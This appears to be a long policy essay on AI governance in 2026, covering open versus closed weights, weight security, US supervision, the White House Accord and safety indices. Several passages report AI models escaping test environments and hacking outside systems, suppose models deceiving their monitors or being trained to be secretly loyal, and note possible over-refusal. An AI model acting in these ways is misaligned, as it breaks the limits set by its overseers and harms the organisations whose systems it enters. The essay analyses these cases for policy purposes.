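Research on open models gives some support to these doubts. Miller and colleagues found that 67% of the papers in their sample fine-tuned a model, often to improve its performance in fields such as chemistry or mathematics, and 27% compressed one to make it cheaper to run. University researchers used GPT-2 to develop a method of processing long texts that is faster and uses less memory, and others adopted it widely. Such improvements can help everyone who builds AI, including careless developers.

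Safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. If papers were a fair measure of effort, outside research would raise the share of all research devoted to safety only where developers devoted less than about 8% of their own research to it. Their share may well be lower than that, but outsiders can't easily check. Papers also differ greatly in their effect. A frontier company may already have better private versions of many capability methods that academics publish, but it can still learn from a safety method that it had little reason to develop.

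Bostrom advised companies to let external researchers work on safety where this would not reveal too much sensitive information. His argument therefore supports giving safety researchers access to models more strongly than it supports publishing weights, which also helps everyone working on capability.

### Security and a company's own safety researchers

Strict weight security can also make research harder for safety staff inside the company. Many study the newest model directly, by training it in different ways, looking for behaviour that monitoring misses, or testing whether they could contain it if it tried to cause harm. If the company lets only a few dozen people work with that model, some safety researchers will have to use an older one, much as outsiders do.

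Safety researchers who keep their access may work more slowly. They may need approval for each experiment or new tool, and they may not be able to use the newest model as a research assistant because the company doesn't trust the model. They also hear about fewer results from colleagues when teams are separated. Capability researchers face the same obstacles, but a company in a race has a commercial reason to remove theirs first.

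Interpretability research could suffer especially, because its raw data are large. If a company let only 5 gigabytes a day leave the secure system that holds its model, a thief would need 400 days to copy a 2-terabyte file of weights. Ordinary text answers would fit easily within that limit, but recording the main activations at all 80 layers of a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 1.3 megabytes per token. Researchers would reach the daily limit after about 3,800 tokens, or six pages of text. They would have to run their analysis inside the secure system and take out only the results.

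Brundage accepts in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security measures can hinder research. Restricting employees' access to weights makes it harder for some to contribute, and compartmentalising information leaves fewer people looking at research problems. He doubts that a company would accept security measures that halved its research speed or drove its researchers to a competitor.

But he argues that almost all uses of a model, even by company researchers, don't require direct access to its weights. A company could build an internal service that lets staff query and fine-tune the model while its weights stay in the data centre. Governments and philanthropists could pay for well-documented designs that several companies adapt, so that each doesn't have to solve the problem alone. Brundage wants to focus on protecting weights because he thinks guarding most research ideas would cost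 too much.

His distinction matters for safety incentives. A well-designed internal service could keep weights secure without excluding many safety researchers, but rules against teams discussing research with each other would hurt them however good the service was. The service would also have to support unusual experiments, including ones that alter a model's internal states. If a company builds only the functions its product teams need, weight security could still make safety research slower and more expensive.

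### What could replace open weights

Research credits pay for use of a company's commercial service, so they help researchers who work by prompting but not those who need to examine activations the service doesn't provide. Government computing power is of little use for interpretability unless someone has published a suitable model to run on it, so it makes open weights more useful instead of replacing them. Researchers across the country also share that computing power. CSET estimated that the first six resources in the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource had about as much capacity as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which might be enough to run several dozen copies of Kimi K3.

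Fellowships can connect outsiders with company researchers. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often mentor people elsewhere or write papers with them, which spreads knowledge about what frontier developers need. But places are limited, and a company that runs a fellowship chooses the fellows and can influence their topics. Bostrom hopes that outsiders will correct a company's optimism, which requires that they be free to pursue questions the company would rather ignore.

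Structured access could support almost all of the research that needs weights, but developers offer little of it because, according to Miller and colleagues, they want to protect their trade secrets, competitive position and revenue. A developer that grants access takes these risks itself, while its competitors share the benefit of any published method. Voluntary access is therefore likely to remain narrower than is best for safety research as a whole.

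Upadhyay and colleagues would instead require each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months of releasing a large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, train on the same data and learn from the large model through distillation. For a model as large as Kimi K3, that means between 14 billion and 140 billion parameters. Researchers could then study faults that come from a particular developer's data and methods and that another company's model might not have. But the analog might not have faults that appear only in very capable models.

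The proposal puts the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759. This looks much too low if the small model has to use identical training data. The estimate is based on 5,700 hours on a single chip for the initial training, enough to process perhaps a few hundred billion tokens, while frontier developers train on many trillions. Several million dollars seems more realistic. Even that would be a small part of a frontier developer's budget, so fear of helping competitors would probably deter companies more than the expense would.

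Researchers without access to frontier models can already study open models, which trail the frontier by a few months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes both this lag and the advantage of open models for safety research. A short lag matters little for methods that work on many generations of models, such as probes. It matters more when a new danger first appears at the frontier. Suppose a closed model develops a new way of deceiving its monitors in January, an open model does the same in July, and outsiders then need six months to find a detector that takes little compute to run. The frontier developer will have gone a year without that detector. Giving outsiders structured access to the closed model from the start could have saved six months.

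A rule against publishing new weights would leave researchers with the models they already have, so much of their work could continue at first. The loss would grow as closed models improved and the last open ones became less like them. If only the United States banned publication, American universities could still use new Chinese models unless another rule forbade it. If China stopped publication too, outside research on the newest kinds of misbehaviour would depend almost entirely on what developers made available, either by choice or because governments forced them to.

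## How governments supervise a small number of developers

When only a few companies hold the weights of the strongest models, a government knows which developers to supervise and can order a dangerous model off the market. But it also relies on those companies for expertise, economic growth and military technology, and they can use that reliance to weaken the rules. The United States tried several kinds of supervision in 2026, with mixed effects on developers' incentives to be careful.

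### Fewer companies to watch

One company controls a closed model. In June 2026, a single government order to Anthropic led to two of its models going offline for every customer. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, no order to Moonshot could have taken that model offline for everyone.

Governments can also inspect each developer more closely when there are fewer of them. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, at least $84 million a year. That would be $14 million per developer if there were six, but only $1.4 million if there were sixty, which would pay for a few specialists and not much computing power.

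CAISI has covered most of the American frontier with only five agreements. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. Government testers can examine versions with weaker safeguards and work in classified facilities. Because they test models from all five companies, they can also notice when one company takes less care than the others.

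Agreements between developers are simpler in a small group too. Six companies form 15 pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty companies form 190.

The high cost of training does more than any restriction on weights to keep the number of frontier developers small. But when weights are restricted, an official who finds a fault in a model after release can still make the developer fix it.

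### When the supervisor needs the companies

Most experts on frontier models work for a leading developer, have worked for one, or hope to. An official who needs their help to interpret a test result can't easily tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse. Officials who deal with the same three companies every week may also come to see the companies' problems as their own, a form of regulatory capture that doesn't require bribery.

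The companies' importance causes a different problem, because a penalty deters a developer only if it expects the government to impose it. Let g be what the developer saves by breaking a rule, F the cost of the penalty, d the probability that inspectors detect the violation, and w the probability that the government then punishes it. A developer that cares only about money obeys if

d × w × F > g

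In an invented case, breaking the rule saves a developer $50 million and the penalty is $500 million. With forty developers, inspectors might detect 15% of violations and the government might punish 90% of those. The expected penalty is $67.5 million, so the developer obeys. With three developers, inspectors might detect 60% of violations, but if the government needs all three developers and punishes only 15% of the violations it detects, the expected penalty is $45 million and the developer breaks the rule. The government would have to punish more than one in six detected violations to make the developer obey.

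The leading companies are large enough to make officials hesitate to shut them down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Shutting down either company for a few months would hurt many investors and customers. Temporary orders against particular models are easier to impose, so the threat of them is more credible.

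Supervision can also keep newcomers out. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue will spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million will spend 40%. Fewer newcomers may mean less pressure to rush. But a company that owes its position partly to the rules also has a reason to spend money on keeping officials friendly, and making its models safer may not be the cheapest way to do that.

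A government that can switch off a careless company's models can do the same to a company it dislikes. Developers then have to guess what will please officials, which may include careful testing but also dropping a safeguard that gets in the government's way.

### One Western project or several

If a few developers are easier to supervise than many, a single developer should be easier still. Aschenbrenner expected that only something close to a government project could keep weights from China, so strict security might push the United States toward one anyway. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging Western efforts to build AGI would be a good idea, considering racing, concentration of power, and security.

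A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. Forethought thinks the benefit of less racing might be modest, since teams within the project could still compete and regulation could restrain racing between several projects too. Competition can also make developers more careful, because rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

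Merging American AI companies into one project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling computing power might speed up American development and widen the lead, leaving more time to pause later. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects, or even by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. American leaders might also find it politically harder to pause at the critical moment if they had merged the companies to beat China.

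In Gan's formula, the hurdle for another month's delay depends heavily on whether there is a foreign rival. With only one developer, it would be 0.25%, as low as under a common rule, because nobody else is competing for the prize. A Chinese project of equal strength would raise it to 5%, the figure for two developers.

Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise to discover wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. The project would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also work closely with the government, which could make it easier for a small group to seize control, for instance by training models to be secretly loyal to them. Officials could design checks on the project and let other companies sell versions of its models, but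 these protections would depend on policy, and a very powerful project might later ignore them. The pressure on competing companies to offer good service in order to survive is harder to abolish.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, and more money and government help to secure them. It would also be a more tempting target, so attackers might try harder and sooner. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China. It also sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects.

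Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralising development in one project would be good or bad overall, but guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. A well-run single project might only train basic models and test their safety, leaving private companies to adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, each might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

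Forethought says its guess could be wrong if only a single project can achieve good enough security, if China lacks the chips to speed up in response, if regulation fails to restrain racing between Western companies, or if somebody finds a reliable way to limit a single project's power. The objection about regulation looks stronger after 2026, since the American government has set no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Somebody who thinks the risk is 50% would accept more concentration of power in exchange for less racing.

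One of Forethought's proposals would stop a leading company from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of its best model. This would reduce the reward for winning without giving everyone the newest model. It would also reduce the time the leader could spend on safety before its rivals caught up.

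### Early access and the June orders

The Trump administration began by removing rules on AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a turn towards caution. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

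An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said that Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry, including David Sacks. The cut to 30 days is evidence of the industry's influence, but not necessarily of capture, because there were reasonable arguments for it. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between closed and open models in hacking. If the review delayed release for the whole period, 90 days would use up between two fifths and three quarters of that gap, while 30 days would use up a quarter at most. Thirty days is still about as long as the 20 business days that are appropriate for most outside evaluations under the European code of practice.

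Giving officials early access to models slightly favours careful developers. A company that already tests its models for a month can give officials access during that time without delaying release, while one that would have released its model at once loses up to a month. However, the framework is voluntary, so the careless company can decline to take part, in which case the order does little to change its behaviour.

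The Commerce Department's use of export controls on 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline until 1 July. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented and traces the change in policy to April, when an announcement revealed how good Anthropic's new Mythos model was at hacking.

The withdrawal showed that the government was willing to act against a leading company, which should make every developer take official concerns more seriously. Developers have a reason to build strong safeguards if they expect those safeguards to protect them from such an order. But the framework that might have explained what officials wanted was not ready until August, so Anthropic could not have prepared to meet it.

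The order may also discourage developers from disclosing dangers. If the two models together earned $20 million a day, an invented figure, 19 days offline would have cost Anthropic $380 million. A developer facing the same loss, who thought that publishing a worrying test result would raise the chance of such an order by ten percentage points, would expect to lose $38 million by publishing it. Testing by CAISI weakens this incentive to stay silent, because officials may discover the danger anyway. The order probably rewarded safeguards and penalised disclosure, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

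OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Limiting a release is a safety practice, since a company can find faults while few people are using the model. A developer loses less by agreeing to such a request if its closest rivals receive one too, because then nobody falls behind. OpenAI may have been in roughly this position, as the government had also restricted Anthropic that summer. But developers can't rely on equal treatment when officials decide case by case. The Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed any requirement for a licence.

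### A rulebook that few can read

The administration finished the testing framework in early August and kept it private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies had met officials at the White House that week, and that smaller developers were unhappy. On 9 September a coalition of policy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

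Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers who knew them could train their models to pass and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. Neither reason justifies hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review may take or what happens to a model that fails.

Secrecy about these rules weakens the incentive to be careful. A small developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, while companies that meet officials regularly can probably work out much of it. Customers don't know what passing means, so they can't prefer a model because it passed. Outsiders can't tell whether officials treated a company leniently because its model was safe or because the company was important, which makes regulatory capture easier and harder to detect.

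### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a government wants to use a model it also supervises. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

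On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal court in California, however, had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer discussed it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

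The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ability is also the main safety advantage of a closed model. A military customer may see it as a danger because the supplier could change or disable a system that soldiers depend on. The military could avoid much of that danger by running a copy of the weights on its own computers, but then the developer could no longer intervene.

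The designation penalised a developer for insisting on limits to how its model could be used. It did not directly make testing or alignment research less worthwhile, since a company could give in to the Pentagon and still spend more on both. But other developers have learned that refusing an important government customer can be expensive. Those that depend most on government contracts will probably be the slowest to insist on safeguards that officials dislike.

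Anthropic could refuse and go to court because it was independent of the government. The staff of a single national project could not easily have done the same. But the government could turn to Anthropic's competitors, so the refusal may have hurt Anthropic more than it constrained the military.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the short text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

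1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
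4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later make these steps compulsory. It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

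The accord's wording on hacking was a response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures. In June the government took a company's models off the market because of what they might do, but in September it responded to actual break-ins with a voluntary accord. A developer comparing the two might conclude that having a very capable model is riskier than having poor controls.

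The accord could still make companies somewhat more careful. On the day they signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach a committee of directors, who would find it harder to claim they had not known. A company that sells shares also takes a legal risk if it tells investors it has controls that it does not have. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

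Gan applies his model of a race to the accord and finds that the accord would not slow development. Each company could still choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and would gain as much from arriving early as before. Three racing developers would therefore still use half their computing power for that research.

A voluntary promise to slow down would not work well in his model either. If every other company kept such a promise, each would gain by breaking it. If only one kept it, the others would slow down a little, but most of the danger would remain:

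| Share of computing power that one developer spends on capability research | Share its rivals then choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all developers had to use the first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Without any restraint the probability is 75%, so one developer acting alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction that a common rule would. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it signed the accord. Its most capable models were on hold after the September escape, and the accord had no provision for Anthropic or Google to stop as well. A fairly modest common rule would do much better in the model. Among common rules that delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the best lowers the probability to 47%.

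The accord might reduce danger by making safety research more effective, but Gan finds that companies would then race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. These results depend on his assumption that full-speed development is extremely dangerous. He also does not model how well auditors find faults, though finding faults is the most direct way the accord could help. His argument is strongest on speed, which the text of the accord does not address.

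Trump has added new bodies since then. On the day of the signing, he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). An intelligence chief is well placed to protect weights from foreign spies, but it is less clear whether he would also press companies to test more or slow down, because the administration wants America to stay ahead.

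### Models that never go on sale

Supervision tied to a model's release can miss the period when a company uses the model only internally. The June order lets officials see a model up to 30 days before it goes on sale, and CAISI's agreements also cover testing before public release. But a company can use a model internally for months without setting a release date. It may have a reason to wait, since releasing the model prompts a review and using it for research does not.

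Officials may not know that an unreleased model exists unless the company tells them. This gap matters more as models do more of a company's own research, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can do serious harm.

The accord improves on the June order here because its controls apply during training as well as deployment. An auditor who follows its text closely should therefore examine internal models. METR and the evaluators working inside OpenAI have begun to do this, but only by invitation and without the power to stop anything.

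IFP recommends that Congress require companies to be more open about their use of AI in AI research by disclosing how they manage the risks, reporting incidents, and publishing specifications of how their models should behave. It also wants protection for whistleblowers. This could be especially valuable for internal models, because employees may be the only people who see a problem, and they risk losing their jobs and perhaps their shares by reporting it.

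Governments could also begin supervision when a company trains a model instead of when it releases one, as Forethought proposes with a central body that approves training. Officials would then learn about dangerous models earlier, and companies would gain nothing from delaying release to avoid a review. Such a system needs inspectors who can work inside the companies without leaking weights or research ideas, and it would be much easier to run for six developers than for sixty. It would also give the government detailed knowledge of models it might want for itself, and the Pentagon dispute suggests this is a real concern.

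### Agreements between competitors

A small group of developers could agree to slow down without waiting for the government. American antitrust law makes this risky because it restricts agreements between competitors that reduce what customers can buy, and a joint delay of better models looks much like such an agreement. Having few companies makes it easier to agree on safety, but also easier to agree to keep prices high, so courts have reason to be suspicious.

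AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies mainly wanted to protect their businesses from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue for a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

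The two requests are consistent, because a company that fears falling behind would want either a rule that binds everyone or permission to make an agreement that does. But a company that only wanted less competition would ask for the same things, so Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable.

Talk of a slowdown has already led to a lawsuit, filed in September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Gan's model suggests that a slowdown would move computing power from research to serving customers, so subscribers could use existing models more but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

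Some safety cooperation between developers is probably legal already. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. On that basis, sharing a method for detecting deception or agreeing on how to test for hacking ability should be fairly easy to defend, while a promise that nobody will train a larger model before June would be harder. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether the authorities need to give clearer guidance.

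Uncertainty about the law discourages the kind of agreement that Gan's model supports. A company can still test more or pause on its own, but asking competitors to do the same becomes riskier. Even the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm's analysis that Gan cites. The companies sought a broad antitrust exemption. One limited to safety standards and temporary pauses, with officials present at the talks and the terms made public, would carry less risk of collusion. Officials would also have to check that no company secretly kept working during a pause.

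A government rule on the speed of development would avoid most of the legal difficulty, since each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The administration has resisted both new safety rules and the exemption. For now, an American developer that wants to slow down has to do so alone or coordinate with rivals and risk a court case.

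## How safety practice compares between open-weight and closed developers

Closed developers do better than open-weight developers in the most detailed comparison of AI companies' safety practices, but open-weight developers do better in a leading comparison of transparency. Both comparisons cover few companies, and they classify some of those companies differently. OpenAI and Meta provide better evidence about cause and effect because each has published some weights and withheld others.

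### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much each indicator should count. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0, and a company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

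| Company | Country | Weights of its best model | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | US | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | Open | 0.88 | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Closed | 0.87 | F | None reported |
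| xAI | US | Closed | 0.65 | D- | None reported |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 0.47 | F | None reported |
| Mistral | France | Open | 0.33 | F | None reported |

The six closed developers average 1.63 and the three open ones 0.56. Most of this gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and without them the closed average falls to 0.95. Z.ai publishes the weights of its best model and scores about the same as Alibaba, which publishes the weights of only its weaker models. Z.ai also scores higher than xAI, which is closed.

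Some of the areas that the Future of Life Institute grades measure published policy, and another measures disclosure. Five companies have published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, and all five keep their best models closed. The grade for risk assessment comes closest to measuring conduct, because it covers tests that companies ran on their current models rather than promises. But most of the evidence comes from the companies, so one that tested thoroughly and published nothing would get an F. The Institute admits that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

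The leading closed developers also have gaps in their safety practices. None of the nine companies reported having independent experts check its tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

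Benchmark results also show no clear split between open and closed models. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse under government rules and company policies. Z.ai's open GLM 5.1 came first with 0.94, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 0.93, while Mistral's open model scored 0.40. GLM 5.1 may refuse too much, since it scored 0.46 on a test of whether models balance helpfulness with avoiding harm. Anyone who downloads it can also train it to stop refusing.

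A company's score on the index depends partly on whether it releases its weights. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which puts open developers at a disadvantage. The privacy indicator gives open developers some credit because people can run a published model without sending their data to anyone. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they probably explain little of the gap.

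### Transparency and release practices

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and the model itself. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every area. But Stanford University (2025) warns that this average is easy to misread, because IBM and AI21 Labs are very transparent and raise it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose much less.

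IBM and AI21 Labs may be transparent for reasons other than their open weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found above-average scores among developers that sell mainly to businesses, those that wrote their own transparency reports, and those that signed the EU's code of practice. IBM and AI21 Labs wrote their own reports, whereas the index's Stanford team had to write them for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

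The two indices also differ in which developers count as open. Stanford scored each developer on one main model, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Stanford counted Meta and Alibaba as open because of Llama 4 and Qwen 3, and Mistral as closed because of Mistral Medium 3. The safety index covered later or different models, which would make Meta and Alibaba closed and Mistral open. Of the eight companies in both indices, only DeepSeek counts as open in both.

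A high transparency score doesn't prove that a developer is careful, since a company could fully disclose that it had tested almost nothing. But disclosure makes neglect easier to notice, which gives the company some reason to be careful.

*Beyond the Binary* surveys release practices as of July 2025, mostly from published policies and announcements, but does not score them. It finds that practices vary widely among both open and closed developers. Mistral, for example, had published a framework for moderating what users type but none for testing what its models could do.

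Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, with few restrictions. This shows that one company may publish a model about as capable as one that another company considers risky. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, though, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

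### Other explanations for the gap

Founders' beliefs alone could make closed developers look more careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight developers fear a catastrophe and spend 10% of their budgets on safety, while eight others don't and spend 2%. Six of the worried developers keep their weights closed, but only two of the others do. Closed developers then spend 8% on average and open ones 4%, even though keeping weights closed has not changed what anyone spends. Real companies partly fit this pattern. Anthropic warns loudly about the dangers of AI and publishes no weights, while the safety index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down those dangers.

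The law also differs between countries. Two of the three open developers in the safety index are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they expect the government to set the rules. China's binding rules cover areas such as privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, but none explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. Chinese companies do take the precautions that the law requires. A national standard requires them to label AI-generated text, and according to the index all three Chinese companies do so, including Alibaba, whose best model is closed. Of the other six companies, only Google has a working watermark for text.

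The EU exempts open-source models from some of its rules, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Publishing weights can therefore reduce legal duties for developers of small models but not for frontier developers.

The effect of revenue is harder to separate from the effect of keeping weights closed. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford large safety teams partly because customers pay for models that nobody else can run. If researchers compared only companies with equal revenue, they would miss any extra safety work funded by revenue from closed models. Money alone does not ensure good safety practice, though, since Alibaba is a huge company and got an F for risk assessment.

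A developer that tests thoroughly is also more likely to discover a danger, which is a good reason to withhold the weights. Closed models would then have undergone more safety tests than open ones even if withholding weights did nothing to encourage testing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, to run more safety tests. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result. It did this to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone were determined to misuse it, since anyone with the weights could do similar training.

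Testing a model after training it to do harm is a harder test than most closed models get. OpenAI gives some outside testers versions of its closed models that don't refuse requests, which reveals dangerous abilities the models already have. Training a model to do harm may also give it new dangerous abilities. OpenAI has less need to consider that possibility for a closed model, because customers can't train it without going through OpenAI.

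OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it in August. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have since appeared, so OpenAI was right not to rely on those safeguards when it judged the risk.

OpenAI also limited the risk by choosing a weaker model. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), it approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI applied its own framework without outside oversight, and that comparing a model with existing ones makes the standard shift over time. A model that seems too dangerous to publish this year may pass next year because another developer has published a similar one.

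OpenAI had much the same staff and safety framework for gpt-oss as for its closed models that summer, so differences in country, wealth or founders' beliefs can't explain why gpt-oss got the extra test. The most likely reason is that the release couldn't be undone, though OpenAI may also have expected unusual public attention for its first open language model in years.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

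Meta disclosed more about safety after it stopped publishing its best models. When it released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, it published no assessment of the model against its own safety framework, which didn't require one. Meta then delayed its largest Llama model, Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products.

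Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the company's tests of the model at length. Several outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, took part and finished their work before Muse Spark went into broad use inside Meta. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta released it because it judged that the safeguards on its service reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

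Meta could hardly have used that argument to publish the weights, since users could have removed the safeguards. Keeping the model closed allowed Meta to release it even though it would have been more dangerous without them. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), version 1.1 also reached the "high risk" threshold in July before safeguards were applied, and Meta released that version too.

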